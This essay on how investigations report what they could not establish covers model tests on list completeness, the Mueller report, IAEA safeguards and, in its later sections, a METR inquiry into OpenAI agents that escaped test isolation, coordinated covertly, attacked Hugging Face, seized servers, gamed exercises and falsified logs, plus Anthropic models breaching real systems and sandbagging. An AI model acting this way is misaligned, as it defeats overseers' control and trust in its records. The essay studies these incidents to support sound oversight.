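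Within the overall figures, the models did much better when records stated how complete they were than when the models had to infer it. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they got both halves right in at least 95% of the pairs where the text explicitly said that one list was complete and the other was not. When they could tell only from the type of source, as with the master index and the highlights digest, they got both right in 6% to 15% of pairs. They nearly always accepted the complete source, but recognised the partial one only 7% to 22% of the time, in effect treating it as complete too.

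Reasoning could reduce accuracy. Some questions prominently mention a complete record but don't establish that the list shown covers everything the question asks about. On partial lists of this kind, Haiku's accuracy fell by 37 percentage points when it had to reason before writing down the two scopes.

Min and colleagues found the same weakness in real documents. They made 533 sets of questions from conference proceedings and drug labels, each asking whether an exact phrase appears in a source. Each model received the whole source, one complete part of it, or an incomplete selection. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, all three models correctly answered "unknown" at least 94% of the time when given a complete part of the proceedings. When given only some of the titles, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" 67% of the time, Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%. The models did much better on the incomplete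 drug-label summaries, which include an explicit statement that they leave things out, answering correctly 85% to 100% of the time.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and answer "unknown" when they have the evidence they need. When Qwen was given the rule but not told to reason, it answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, including all 266 where it had the full list of titles.

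The two labels don't allow for degrees of belief, which an investigator should have. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the fictional conference published a paper with that title, and the digest lists a random half of the conference's papers. If the title isn't listed, the chance falls to about 5%. A model that answered "probably not" would be right, but the test has no label for that answer. It is still a good test of whether a model can write an honest finding, because "certified negative" is close to "shown false", and a partial list can't support that verdict.

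### Noticing that text is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a simpler task. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software code. They then gave the model both the original and the shortened version and asked it to list the missing lines. The task required no judgment about completeness, and an ordinary file-comparison program could do it perfectly.

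Fu and colleagues tested 14 models on 4,302 such problems. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, had the best average, at 71%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70% with reasoning, GPT-4.1 scored 49%, and the weakest model scored 15%. No model scored above 40% on the software code. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to newer ones.

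When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% at finding the insertions. Across poems and code, the same models did 56.9% worse on average with deletions than with insertions. The researchers suspect the cause is the models' attention mechanism, which gives weight to pieces of text, because a deleted line leaves no text to weigh. When they put a placeholder where each line had been, scores rose by 35.7% on average. That fits the explanation, though a placeholder also makes the task easier by marking where each line is missing.

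Enke's hint worked similarly, by giving people a visible stand-in for the evidence they could not see. Whoever compiles a file can do the same by inserting a marked page for each missing document, which is easier than expecting every later reader to notice the gap.

### Trained investigators and long files

Most participants in these experiments were students or other laboratory volunteers, and none had to investigate anything. Trained investigators might do better, because their procedures often require them to list what they have not seen. But training doesn't prevent the errors completely, since professional doctors declared two treatments for bleeding equally effective after far too small a trial. Investigators also work with evidence far more complicated than six numbers, and complicated evidence made Enke's participants more forgetful.

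The tests of language models leave a similar gap. The three models that Min and colleagues used were much weaker than the best available in 2026, which may recognise that a digest contains only highlights. The AbsenceBench problems averaged only about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, including both versions of the text. Scores were already lower on longer poems, and a real case file can be hundreds of times longer. A case file also rarely comes with an intact original for comparison.

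None of these experiments tested whether people or models count repeated blind tests as independent. Researchers could test the other mistakes more realistically by taking a finished case file, removing documents whose contents are known, and asking experienced investigators to write their findings. They could then count how many investigators noticed the gaps and how many reported the missing material as clean.

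## How investigations report what they could not establish

After investigators identify the gaps in their evidence, they have to describe them in writing, and other people then shorten those descriptions. Robert Mueller's inquiry is a useful example because almost every version of its main finding is public. The US Justice Department appointed Mueller as special counsel, a prosecutor with unusual independence, in May 2017 to investigate Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, including any links between the Russian government and Donald Trump's campaign.

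### What Mueller could not see

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary to Volume I*, Mueller's office explained why its picture was incomplete:

- Some people invoked the Fifth Amendment. The office did not think they were suitable for immunity, which would have let it compel them to talk.
- Justice Department policies led the office to limit its pursuit of some information, such as what lawyers and self-described journalists knew.
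- Legal privilege presumably protected some of the material the office had obtained, so a separate team kept it from the investigators.
- Some of the people who did talk gave false or incomplete answers.
- Many witnesses and documents were abroad.
- Some people, including some associated with the campaign, had deleted messages or used apps that encrypt them or do not keep them.

The office called all of this "unavailable information". The second item is partly unexamined evidence, because the office might have learned more from some of those people but held back as a matter of policy. The false answers are harder to spot than the other gaps because a file that contains a lie looks complete.

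The office could not rule out that the missing information would "shed additional light on (or cast in a new light)" the events it described. A deleted message might have revealed a conspiracy or supported a witness's innocent account that nobody could check.

Mueller (2019) wrote in *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election* that the investigation "did not establish" that members of the campaign conspired or coordinated with the Russian government in its interference. He explained that there could still be some evidence for a claim the investigation "did not establish", because his office wrote that it had established something only when it had substantial, credible evidence and was confident.

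Just Security's *Guide to the Mueller Report's Findings on Collusion* points out that Mueller's office used different wording when it found no evidence. For example, the office said it "did not identify evidence" that any American had conspired with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind a social media campaign that favoured Trump.

"Did not establish" is therefore close to "not shown", but an outsider can still learn something from it. Suppose she was 30% confident that there was a conspiracy. She thinks such a large inquiry had a 60% chance of establishing a real conspiracy and no chance of establishing a false one. When the inquiry does not establish one, her confidence falls to about 15%. If she thinks the lies, deletions and absent witnesses cut that 60% chance to 20%, it falls only to about 26%. She would also have to weigh the numerous links between the campaign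 and Russia that the inquiry did find.

### From "did not establish" to "exoneration"

Mueller gave his report to the attorney general, William Barr, on 22 March 2019. Two days later Barr sent Congress a short letter, which ABC News' *Read* (2019) reproduces. Barr quoted the words "did not establish", but his own summary said that the investigation "did not find" that the campaign had conspired with Russia. He also used "did not find" for the Internet Research Agency, so a reader of the letter could not tell that Mueller had described the evidence differently in the two cases.

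The same day, the Associated Press's *Mueller report finds no Trump-Russia collusion, but does not exonerate president* (2019) reported that the investigation "did not find evidence" of a conspiracy. KSBY's *Mueller finds no proof of collusion with Russia or obstruction by Trump* (2019) quotes Trump's tweet claiming "Complete and Total EXONERATION".

Barr made a similar change within one sentence of his letter. He quoted Mueller's remark that the evidence "does not establish" that Trump was involved in an underlying crime, then drew a conclusion about Trump's intent from "the absence of such evidence", though he added that the absence was not decisive.

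In his letter to Congress, Barr also left out the limits of the search. He wrote that Mueller's team had interviewed about 500 witnesses, issued more than 2,800 subpoenas and carried out nearly 500 search warrants, but he did not mention the deleted messages, the false answers or the witnesses abroad. A reader could easily conclude that the team had seen nearly everything.

Mueller objected in his *Letter to AG Barr from Special Counsel Robert Mueller* (2019), dated 27 March. He reminded Barr that he had already sent the introductions and summaries of both volumes, with redactions marked. According to Wikipedia's *Mueller report*, he complained of "public confusion" and wanted Barr to release the summaries at once, but Barr declined. The public got the redacted report in April, but Time magazine still used the phrase "no evidence" when it summarised the findings on Trump and Russia.

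### The second volume

Barr's letter also quoted Mueller's statement that his report "does not exonerate" Trump. That statement comes from the second volume, which is about whether Trump obstructed the investigations. Mueller made it for reasons other than the missing evidence, though people often connect the two.

Mueller had plenty of evidence about what Trump did, much of it public, but had difficulty deciding what to conclude from it. BuzzFeed News' *Mueller Said He Would Have Exonerated Trump On Obstruction* quotes him as writing that the evidence about Trump's actions and intent "presents difficult issues" that kept him from concluding that no crime had occurred. He said that if he had been confident that Trump had not obstructed justice, he would have stated it.

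Mueller was also unwilling to conclude that Trump had committed a crime. Justice Department policy forbids indicting a sitting president, and Mueller thought it unfair to accuse someone who could not answer the accusation at trial. So he set out the evidence on both sides and gave no verdict. Barr and his deputy, Rod Rosenstein, then decided that the evidence was insufficient to establish obstruction.

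### The defence of Barr's letter

Barr has a reasonable defence. The regulation under which Mueller reported required him to explain whom he had charged and whom he had not. Federal prosecutors bring a charge only if they think the admissible evidence would probably win a conviction and sustain it on appeal, so they decline to charge whether the evidence is weak or absent. Prosecutors also don't certify that people are innocent. If they did, anyone they investigated and could not clear would stay under suspicion indefinitely.

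Barr also never wrote that Trump was exonerated, and he quoted Mueller's statement that the report did not exonerate him. He told Congress that he was still reviewing the report and meant to release as much of it as he could. Some readers thought Mueller himself had obscured his findings. The Washington Times (2019) complained that he put his most important conclusion in the last third of a 63-word sentence and didn't mention it in any heading in his table of contents.

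Barr's quotation started partway through Mueller's sentence. He left out the part where Mueller wrote that Russia had worked to help Trump win and that the campaign had expected to benefit from material Russia stole and released.

The defence works well for the decision not to charge anyone, but less well for the letter as a public document. Congress and the public also wanted to know what had happened, and "did not find" sounds like an answer. Barr could have used Mueller's "did not establish" throughout and added a sentence about the gaps without weakening his case for bringing no charges.

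### Believing a claim and treating it as true

The defence relies on Tuzet's distinction between what is plausibly true and what a court should treat as true. A lack of evidence can support either kind of conclusion, but for different reasons.

If a good search finds no evidence for a claim, we can conclude that the claim is plausibly false, which is a conclusion about the facts. A second kind of conclusion depends on the *burden of proof*, the rule about which side has to prove its case. If the side with the burden fails to meet it, the court should treat that side's claim as false, however likely the judge thinks it is to be true.

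Suppose the auditor has seen all the evidence against the department head and is 70% confident that he knowingly approved false claims. A criminal court that convicts only above about 95% would acquit him, while a civil court that needs just over 50% would order him to repay the money. Both courts could share her 70% estimate, so neither verdict gives her a reason to change it.

An acquittal is some evidence of innocence to someone who knows only the verdict, but it is far from proof. If criminal courts acquit 90% of innocent defendants and 30% of guilty ones, a stranger who thought a defendant was 50% likely to be guilty should lower that to 25% after learning of an acquittal.

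Who should bear the burden of proof is mostly a question of values. For example, Tuzet notes that the presumption of innocence protects individual liberty. Under the opposite presumption, as in a witch-hunt, a court would convict everyone who could not produce evidence in their own favour.

People misuse the distinction. Trump's supporters could treat a decision not to charge him as proof that nothing happened, and his opponents could treat "does not exonerate" as a finding of guilt. Employers, voters and safety evaluators aren't bound by a criminal court's burden of proof, but they each need some rule for what to do when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

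### The WilmerHale review

Once Mueller's report was public, anyone could compare it with Barr's letter. PolitiFact did so by setting the letter's quotations beside the passages they came from. Outsiders usually can't check a summary of a company's internal review this way.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The company rehired him days later. In December, a special committee of the reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events surrounding his removal.

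OpenAI announced the results in March 2024 with a summary of the findings. By its account, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including executives and members of the old board. The firm had the resources and authority it needed for a comprehensive review. It considered management and governance issues raised with the old board and others it identified itself.

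According to the summary, WilmerHale found that:

- a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his removal
- the old board's public statement accurately described its decision and its reasons
- the decision did not stem from worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners
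- the old board acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond
- the old board acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last finding is only that the board did not *have* to remove him. That would be true if he had done nothing wrong, or if he had done something that a reasonable board could either punish or forgive. The summary leaves both possibilities open, since it also concludes that the old board was entitled to do what it did.

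The finding that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons doesn't confirm that Altman was less than candid, because the board could have been mistaken about him. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" also doesn't show that he was candid.

Some press reports nevertheless described Altman as "exonerated". The new board also went further than WilmerHale's published findings, but on the separate question of who should run the company. Its members unanimously concluded that Altman and Greg Brockman, who had lost his board seat the day Altman was fired, were the right leaders for OpenAI. A board can reasonably make that judgment even when a review has mixed findings.

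In 2026, *The New Yorker* reported that there was no written report of WilmerHale's review. This is compatible with OpenAI's account that WilmerHale briefed the special committee several times and the committee released a summary. Lawyers can have innocent reasons to report orally, such as protecting people who spoke in confidence or not creating a document that an opponent could demand in a lawsuit. The lack of a written report is therefore weak evidence that the findings were worse than the summary suggests.

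But without a published report, outsiders have nothing to check the summary against. OpenAI states that "many" employees cooperated, but not how many declined. It also doesn't state whether WilmerHale failed to get any records it wanted, or how sure the firm had to be before it made a finding. Mueller's office disclosed gaps of all these kinds. The old board accused Altman of misleading it, but no finding on that has been published either way.

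### Audit opinions

Auditors have less freedom to choose their wording. IAASA's standard distinguishes an adverse opinion, which is for accounts that are badly wrong, from a disclaimer, which is for accounts the auditor could not check.

The standard also makes these opinions hard to miss. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must put "Disclaimer of Opinion" in a heading and explain her reasons in a separate section. She also may not give a clean opinion on one part of the accounts, such as the cash balance, because that would contradict the disclaimer. Without this rule, a company could quote the clean opinion and leave out the disclaimer.

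If managers stop an auditor from seeing something after she has accepted the job, she must ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, she looks for another way to get the evidence. If she can't get it, and undetected errors could affect the accounts throughout, she must resign where that is practical and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

To choose between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer, the auditor still has to estimate how much undiscovered errors could affect the financial statements, which is difficult because she has not seen them. A client who wants the qualified opinion, the milder of the two, has an incentive to argue that the records she could not examine contain nothing important.

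### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reports every year on whether states have kept their nuclear material in peaceful use. The conclusions it can draw about a state depend on how much the state lets it see.

Most states have a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, under which they declare their nuclear material and inspectors check it. Many also have an *additional protocol*, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA says it can credibly assure other countries that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities only if the state has both.

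| What the state grants | What the IAEA can conclude |
|---|---|
| Both agreements, and the IAEA has completed its evaluation | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Both agreements, but the evaluation is unfinished | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Safeguards at selected facilities only (the five nuclear-weapon states) | Safeguarded material at those facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards under the agreed rules |

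For 2024, the IAEA drew the first of these, which it calls the *broader conclusion*, for 75 states. For another 61 that had both agreements, it could draw a conclusion only about the material they had declared. In 2026, the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, gave the corresponding figures as 75 and 63. The narrower conclusion is not an accusation, because a harmless state may receive it while the IAEA completes its evaluation.

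The conclusions also have to be renewed. For 2019, IAEA (2020) could not repeat the broader conclusion for one state that had held it before. Even the narrower conclusion is in doubt for some states with very little nuclear material, because an older type of agreement excuses them from sending an initial report on all their material. IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion about them.

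### Iran

Iran now gives the IAEA so little access that the agency can draw almost no conclusions about Iran's nuclear material. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. In its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA estimated that just before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The agency could give no information about the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

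In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA wrote that it still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began.

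The IAEA separates what it has established from what it cannot verify. Its board ruled in June 2025 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The agency has not concluded that Iran diverted the missing uranium to a weapon. When satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, the IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels.

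In March 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, wrote that there was no evidence that Iran was building a bomb, but that his agency could not confirm that Iran's programme was entirely peaceful until Iran cooperated. Fakti.bg's *No nuclear weapons found in Iran* reported both points, but its headline included only the first. It is also a mistake to assume that unaccounted-for uranium must be going into a weapon. Many people made a similar assumption about Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons before the 2003 invasion. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) warned against this mistake when it published the text of the November report.

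Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is evidence too, but its strength depends on how likely an innocent government would be to refuse. Iran argues that normal inspections are "materially impracticable" under attack (PressTV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026). A government with nothing to hide might also fear that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call the refusal "stonewalling" and point out that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to inspecting the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

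Iran's explanation fits the bombed sites better than the undamaged ones. By the IAEA's count, the attacks of June 2025 left 13 declared facilities unharmed, three of them at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Murphy reports that inspectors visited only Bushehr in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting. The other ten facilities include a research reactor in Tehran, which inspectors could visit without going near the bombed enrichment plants. Iran let inspectors into Bushehr in June 2026 even though attacks had been reported there that spring, which weakens any argument that it kept them out of the other sites because the 2026 attacks put every site at risk.

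## Estimating what an investigation did not see: the Hugging Face incident

Mueller's office and the IAEA could describe what they had not seen, but they could measure little of it. Investigators of an AI incident can sometimes measure more, because computers record much of what the models do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, estimated how much of the evidence its investigators had missed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, carried out the work with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

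In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. It ran them as *agents*, which work through a task by themselves using software tools, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had exercises that nobody could solve in the permitted way. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the site's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible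 until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### What the investigators had and lacked

Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and chain of thought
- a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files
- interviews with nine OpenAI researchers
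- free use of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data, worth about $400,000

They lacked three important kinds of evidence:

- *Events outside OpenAI's dates.* OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May.
- *The compromise of OpenAI's own systems.* By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control over a cluster of OpenAI's computers.
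- *The main model.* An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away, even from its own researchers, so the team could not question it or test how it would behave in other circumstances.

The team also left some evidence unexamined. It had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but the team did not have time to read much of the analysis for three of them. It did not look closely at how agents finally tried to cheat when their time ran out, so the right verdict on that question is "not assessed".

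The team relied mostly on what OpenAI told it about the early part of the period. OpenAI reset the server on 6 July, which erased its messages, and the team saw only one transcript from before the reset. OpenAI assured the team that nothing critical to the attack was missing from the days in between.

### The coverage estimate

The team used the message board to check whether its transcripts were complete. If it held the transcripts of nearly all the agents involved, it should have been able to find the author of nearly any message on the board. It proceeded in four steps:

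1. It drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out shared files.
2. An AI agent searched every transcript for the action that wrote each message, and tried again with other methods if it failed.
3. It found the exact action for 93 messages.
4. For six more it found the agent that probably wrote the message, or started a script that did, but not the action itself. It could not find an author for the last one.

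So the team could trace 99 messages to an agent and 93 to an action. METR concludes from the first figure that the agents in its transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and from the second that it held a record of a bit over 90% of that activity. The second figure is lower because many transcripts were incomplete. Some ended early, and others lost a stretch of activity when the agent's software environment restarted.

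The appendix's text lists six messages with a known author but no known action, but its table divides them into groups of three, two, one and one, which makes seven and brings the table's total to 101 messages. One message may be in two groups, or one count may be wrong.

A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. The rule of three applies only when there are no misses, but the same reasoning with one miss in 100 puts the share of messages from unknown authors below about 4.7%, with 95% confidence. The sample therefore barely supports "over 95%", and "well over" describes the best estimate of 99%. If the team matched even one of the other messages to the wrong agent, the upper bound would rise to about 6.2%.

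The best estimate is that 93% of the agents' activity was recorded, and the sample rules out anything below about 87%. The team's second estimate, based on the restarts, suggested that the restarts had erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they found the board, which is consistent with the sample.

Even 1% of the board's roughly 63,000 messages is about 630, and a rare but serious event could be among them. The sample also covers only activity on the board. OpenAI chose most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would probably appear in neither the transcripts nor the sample.

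The team looked for other channels and found several, including an earlier message board and files agents shared on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the messages agents exchanged through the internal server. The team thought this estimate was plausible but did not check it carefully. The team's own search covered mostly agents that had used the main board, so it would have been least likely to find a group that never used it.

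### How the picture changed

The team's first set of transcripts was much less complete. It began with about 80, and OpenAI added about 200 more during the first visit. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The team wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it did not know how complete the data was. It then sent OpenAI a list of the data it needed to determine this. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data and let the team describe the gaps, because assembling the rest would take much longer.

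On the second visit, the team tried for the first time to trace messages to their authors. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found authors for only three of those in its roughly 285 transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found authors for six of the 15. It also repeated the search with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts, which had looked the most relevant to the attack, covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity in it.

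The transcripts included at least six of the authors and the first search found three, so its sensitivity was at most 50%. Missing a match makes coverage look worse than it is, which is safer than matching a message to the wrong agent and making coverage look better than it is.

OpenAI then invited the team back and gave it 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. They came from a simple search for all the ExploitGym transcripts from the two models that mentioned the board's address between 7 and 13 July, and the team knew this rule. This set let the team trace 99 messages out of 100.

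The new data also changed the findings. The team learned that some agents had successfully falsified their records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. It also learned that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated hundreds of others. If the team had published after the second visit, its report would not have mentioned any successful falsification, and readers could easily have concluded that the records were sound.

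### Falsified records

Investigators can use a sample to measure how many records are missing, but they will count a falsified record as present. A falsified record lowers sensitivity and leaves coverage unchanged, as a forged invoice does in a file that an auditor reads.

Agents falsified log entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases the team found were small tests and easy to spot. The real number is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. In the reasoning the team saw, the false entries were meant to fool the automated scorer, not people, but such entries can also mislead an investigator.

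The team also searched for agents that planned to falsify their chains of thought and found none. Investigators can therefore compare the log with an agent's reasoning, which may reveal that an entry is false.

METR thinks it unlikely that agents falsified records so well that nobody would notice, because there is a large gap between the crude tests it found and tampering that leaves no trace. If agents had crossed that gap, the team would expect to have seen some attempts of intermediate quality. This is an argument from silence. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% belief in perfect tampering. She thinks the team would have noticed intermediate attempts 70% of the time if perfect tampering had occurred, and never if it had not. Learning that the team noticed none should lower her belief to about 7%.

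Agents might also have announced such a success on the message board. The team saw no announcement, but it did not search thoroughly for one, so the lack of a sighting is only weak evidence that no such success occurred.

### What the team could not rule out

METR states that it "cannot rule out" seven possibilities, in those words or very similar ones. The searches behind these statements differ greatly.

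| What the team could not rule out | The search behind it |
|---|---|
| Agents falsified transcripts more subtly or extensively than it saw | An AI search of all the transcripts, which missed some known cases |
| Agents edited or deleted records of their earlier actions | AI searches found many attempts, but no successes by 13 July |
| After 13 July, agents deliberately caused restarts that erased records | None, because this was outside OpenAI's dates |
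| Agents changed or deleted messages on the board | An AI search found only failed attempts, but the team had no transcripts from the last days before OpenAI copied the board |
| Models other than the two known ones took part | The transcripts came from those two models, and the team traced 99 of 100 messages to them |
| Agents made clearer attempts to deceive people than it saw | An AI search of all the transcripts found only rare and fairly weak examples |
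| GPT-5.6 Sol misled the team in its analysis | No dedicated search, although the team noticed no lies |

The strongest evidence is about other models, which probably wrote less than 5% of the board's messages, by the same calculation as before. The team did no search to support its statement about restarts after 13 July, so the verdict there is "not assessed".

Coverage was high for attempts to deceive people, so the main uncertainty is sensitivity, or how likely the search was to notice an attempt in a transcript it covered. Agents had given harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files and code, but the team found nothing much more serious. Suppose three transcripts contained a much clearer attempt. If the AI search had an independent 50% chance of noticing each one, it would have missed all three one time in eight. It would have missed them every time if all three fell within the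 same blind spot.

The possible changes to the message board show how limiting an investigation's scope can affect evidence within that scope. The investigation covered events up to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. By 19 July, agents had enough control over the server to change old messages fairly easily. The team thinks such changes are unlikely to have affected its data much, partly because agents had little reason to make them. But it had no transcripts from those days that could show whether they did.

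### AI agents as analysts

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and three people could have read only a tiny fraction of them in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages. The team checked selected passages, but often had to accept the model's account of what had happened. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The AI analysts made some obvious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and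 it suggested that the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, since other agents had approved it.

That second opinion added little, because a model that sympathised with the agents once is likely to do so again. The bias also affects what the team did find. METR worries that the analysts made the agents look more honest than they were, or more impressive and better coordinated. It thinks a careful human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

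The team's transcripts did not record when each action took place, so it estimated the times from clues such as clock readings. It could test this part of the analysis more rigorously than the rest because it had some correct answers to compare with. It hid known clock readings one at a time and estimated each from the others. Across about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the hidden reading.

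The team could have tested its search for deception in a similar way. For example, it could have written several transcripts in which an agent deceives someone, mixed them with the real ones, and counted how many the AI analysts reported. Kaur recommends this kind of positive control, but the team gives no such detection rate for deception.

### The scope and the precedent

Some critics argued that the investigation had left out the most important events. They found the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own computers more alarming than the break-in at Hugging Face. The agreed questions also left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The critics doubted that the team was independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and decide whether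 to invite outsiders again.

OpenAI describes some of these events in its own report. On 27 June, for example, its staff traced a security alert to agents that were using a message board and trying to reach other systems, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But outsiders have to take much of this account on trust, because the METR team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to check it. OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

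The criticism of the scope barely weakens the team's findings about 7 to 13 July. It matters more for judging how dangerous the agents were, because the investigation excluded the days when they had the most control over OpenAI's systems. The team lists these exclusions, so readers can see that its silence about those days is no reason for reassurance.

The doubts about independence are harder to settle. METR admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes. It calls the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations.

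That view has good support, since OpenAI twice invited the team back after it pointed out gaps, and the last set of transcripts greatly improved the report. But the team could not have insisted on either visit. If OpenAI had not made the second invitation, the public would have had a report based on about 30% of the relevant activity. The exercise is therefore a better precedent for measuring gaps in evidence than for giving outsiders the power to fill them.

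### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and found no attempt at concealment in any of the four.

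Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents, missed the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more incidents. The first search caught three of the four incidents now known, so its sensitivity appears to have been at most about 75%. The wider search covered more transcripts, but it was not necessarily better at detecting incidents in them.

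The finding about concealment is based on much less material, only four incidents. Investigators can study each one closely, so they may be quite likely to notice any concealment. But even if the four were typical of all such incidents, finding no concealment in them would rule out only concealment rates above about 53%, with 95% confidence.

The incidents a search finds may not be typical, because a model that hides its actions well is harder to catch. Suppose there were ten incidents, and the model concealed its actions in five of them. If the search has a 10% chance of finding each concealed incident, there is a 59% chance that it finds none of the five. In that case, no incident it found would involve concealment, even though half of all the incidents did.

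The models also had little reason to hide anything. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. If a model believed what it was told, its openness is weak evidence about how it would act if it knew it was breaking into a real company. OpenAI's agents did have a reason to conceal their actions, because they expected a scorer to check them, and some falsified their logs.

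Anthropic's assessment also leaves out an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic planned to assess the transcripts from this test separately, and has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently.

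## What a failed capability test shows about an AI model

METR's team and Anthropic were studying what models had already done, whereas capability tests examine what a model could do. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have been tested badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that a success proves a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but that a failure cannot prove an upper bound.

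Successes need checking too. OpenAI's agents found the right answers to unsolvable ExploitGym exercises, and a tester who saw only those answers would have credited the agents with the wrong skill. The tester can check a success by reading the transcript to see how the model did it. After a failure, the transcript shows only what the model tried, so the tester still doesn't know what it could have done with better tools or more time.

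### Why a model might fail

Suppose a model fails every hacking task an evaluator gives it. The table lists six possible explanations, the last of which is usually called *sandbagging*.

| Explanation | Check that would separate it from inability |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | No single check, so the evaluator has to test the other explanations |
| Weak prompting or tools | Improve them, or let another team try, and see whether the score rises |
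| Refusal | Read the transcripts, and test a version without safety training |
| Too few attempts or too little time | Raise the budget until the score stops rising |
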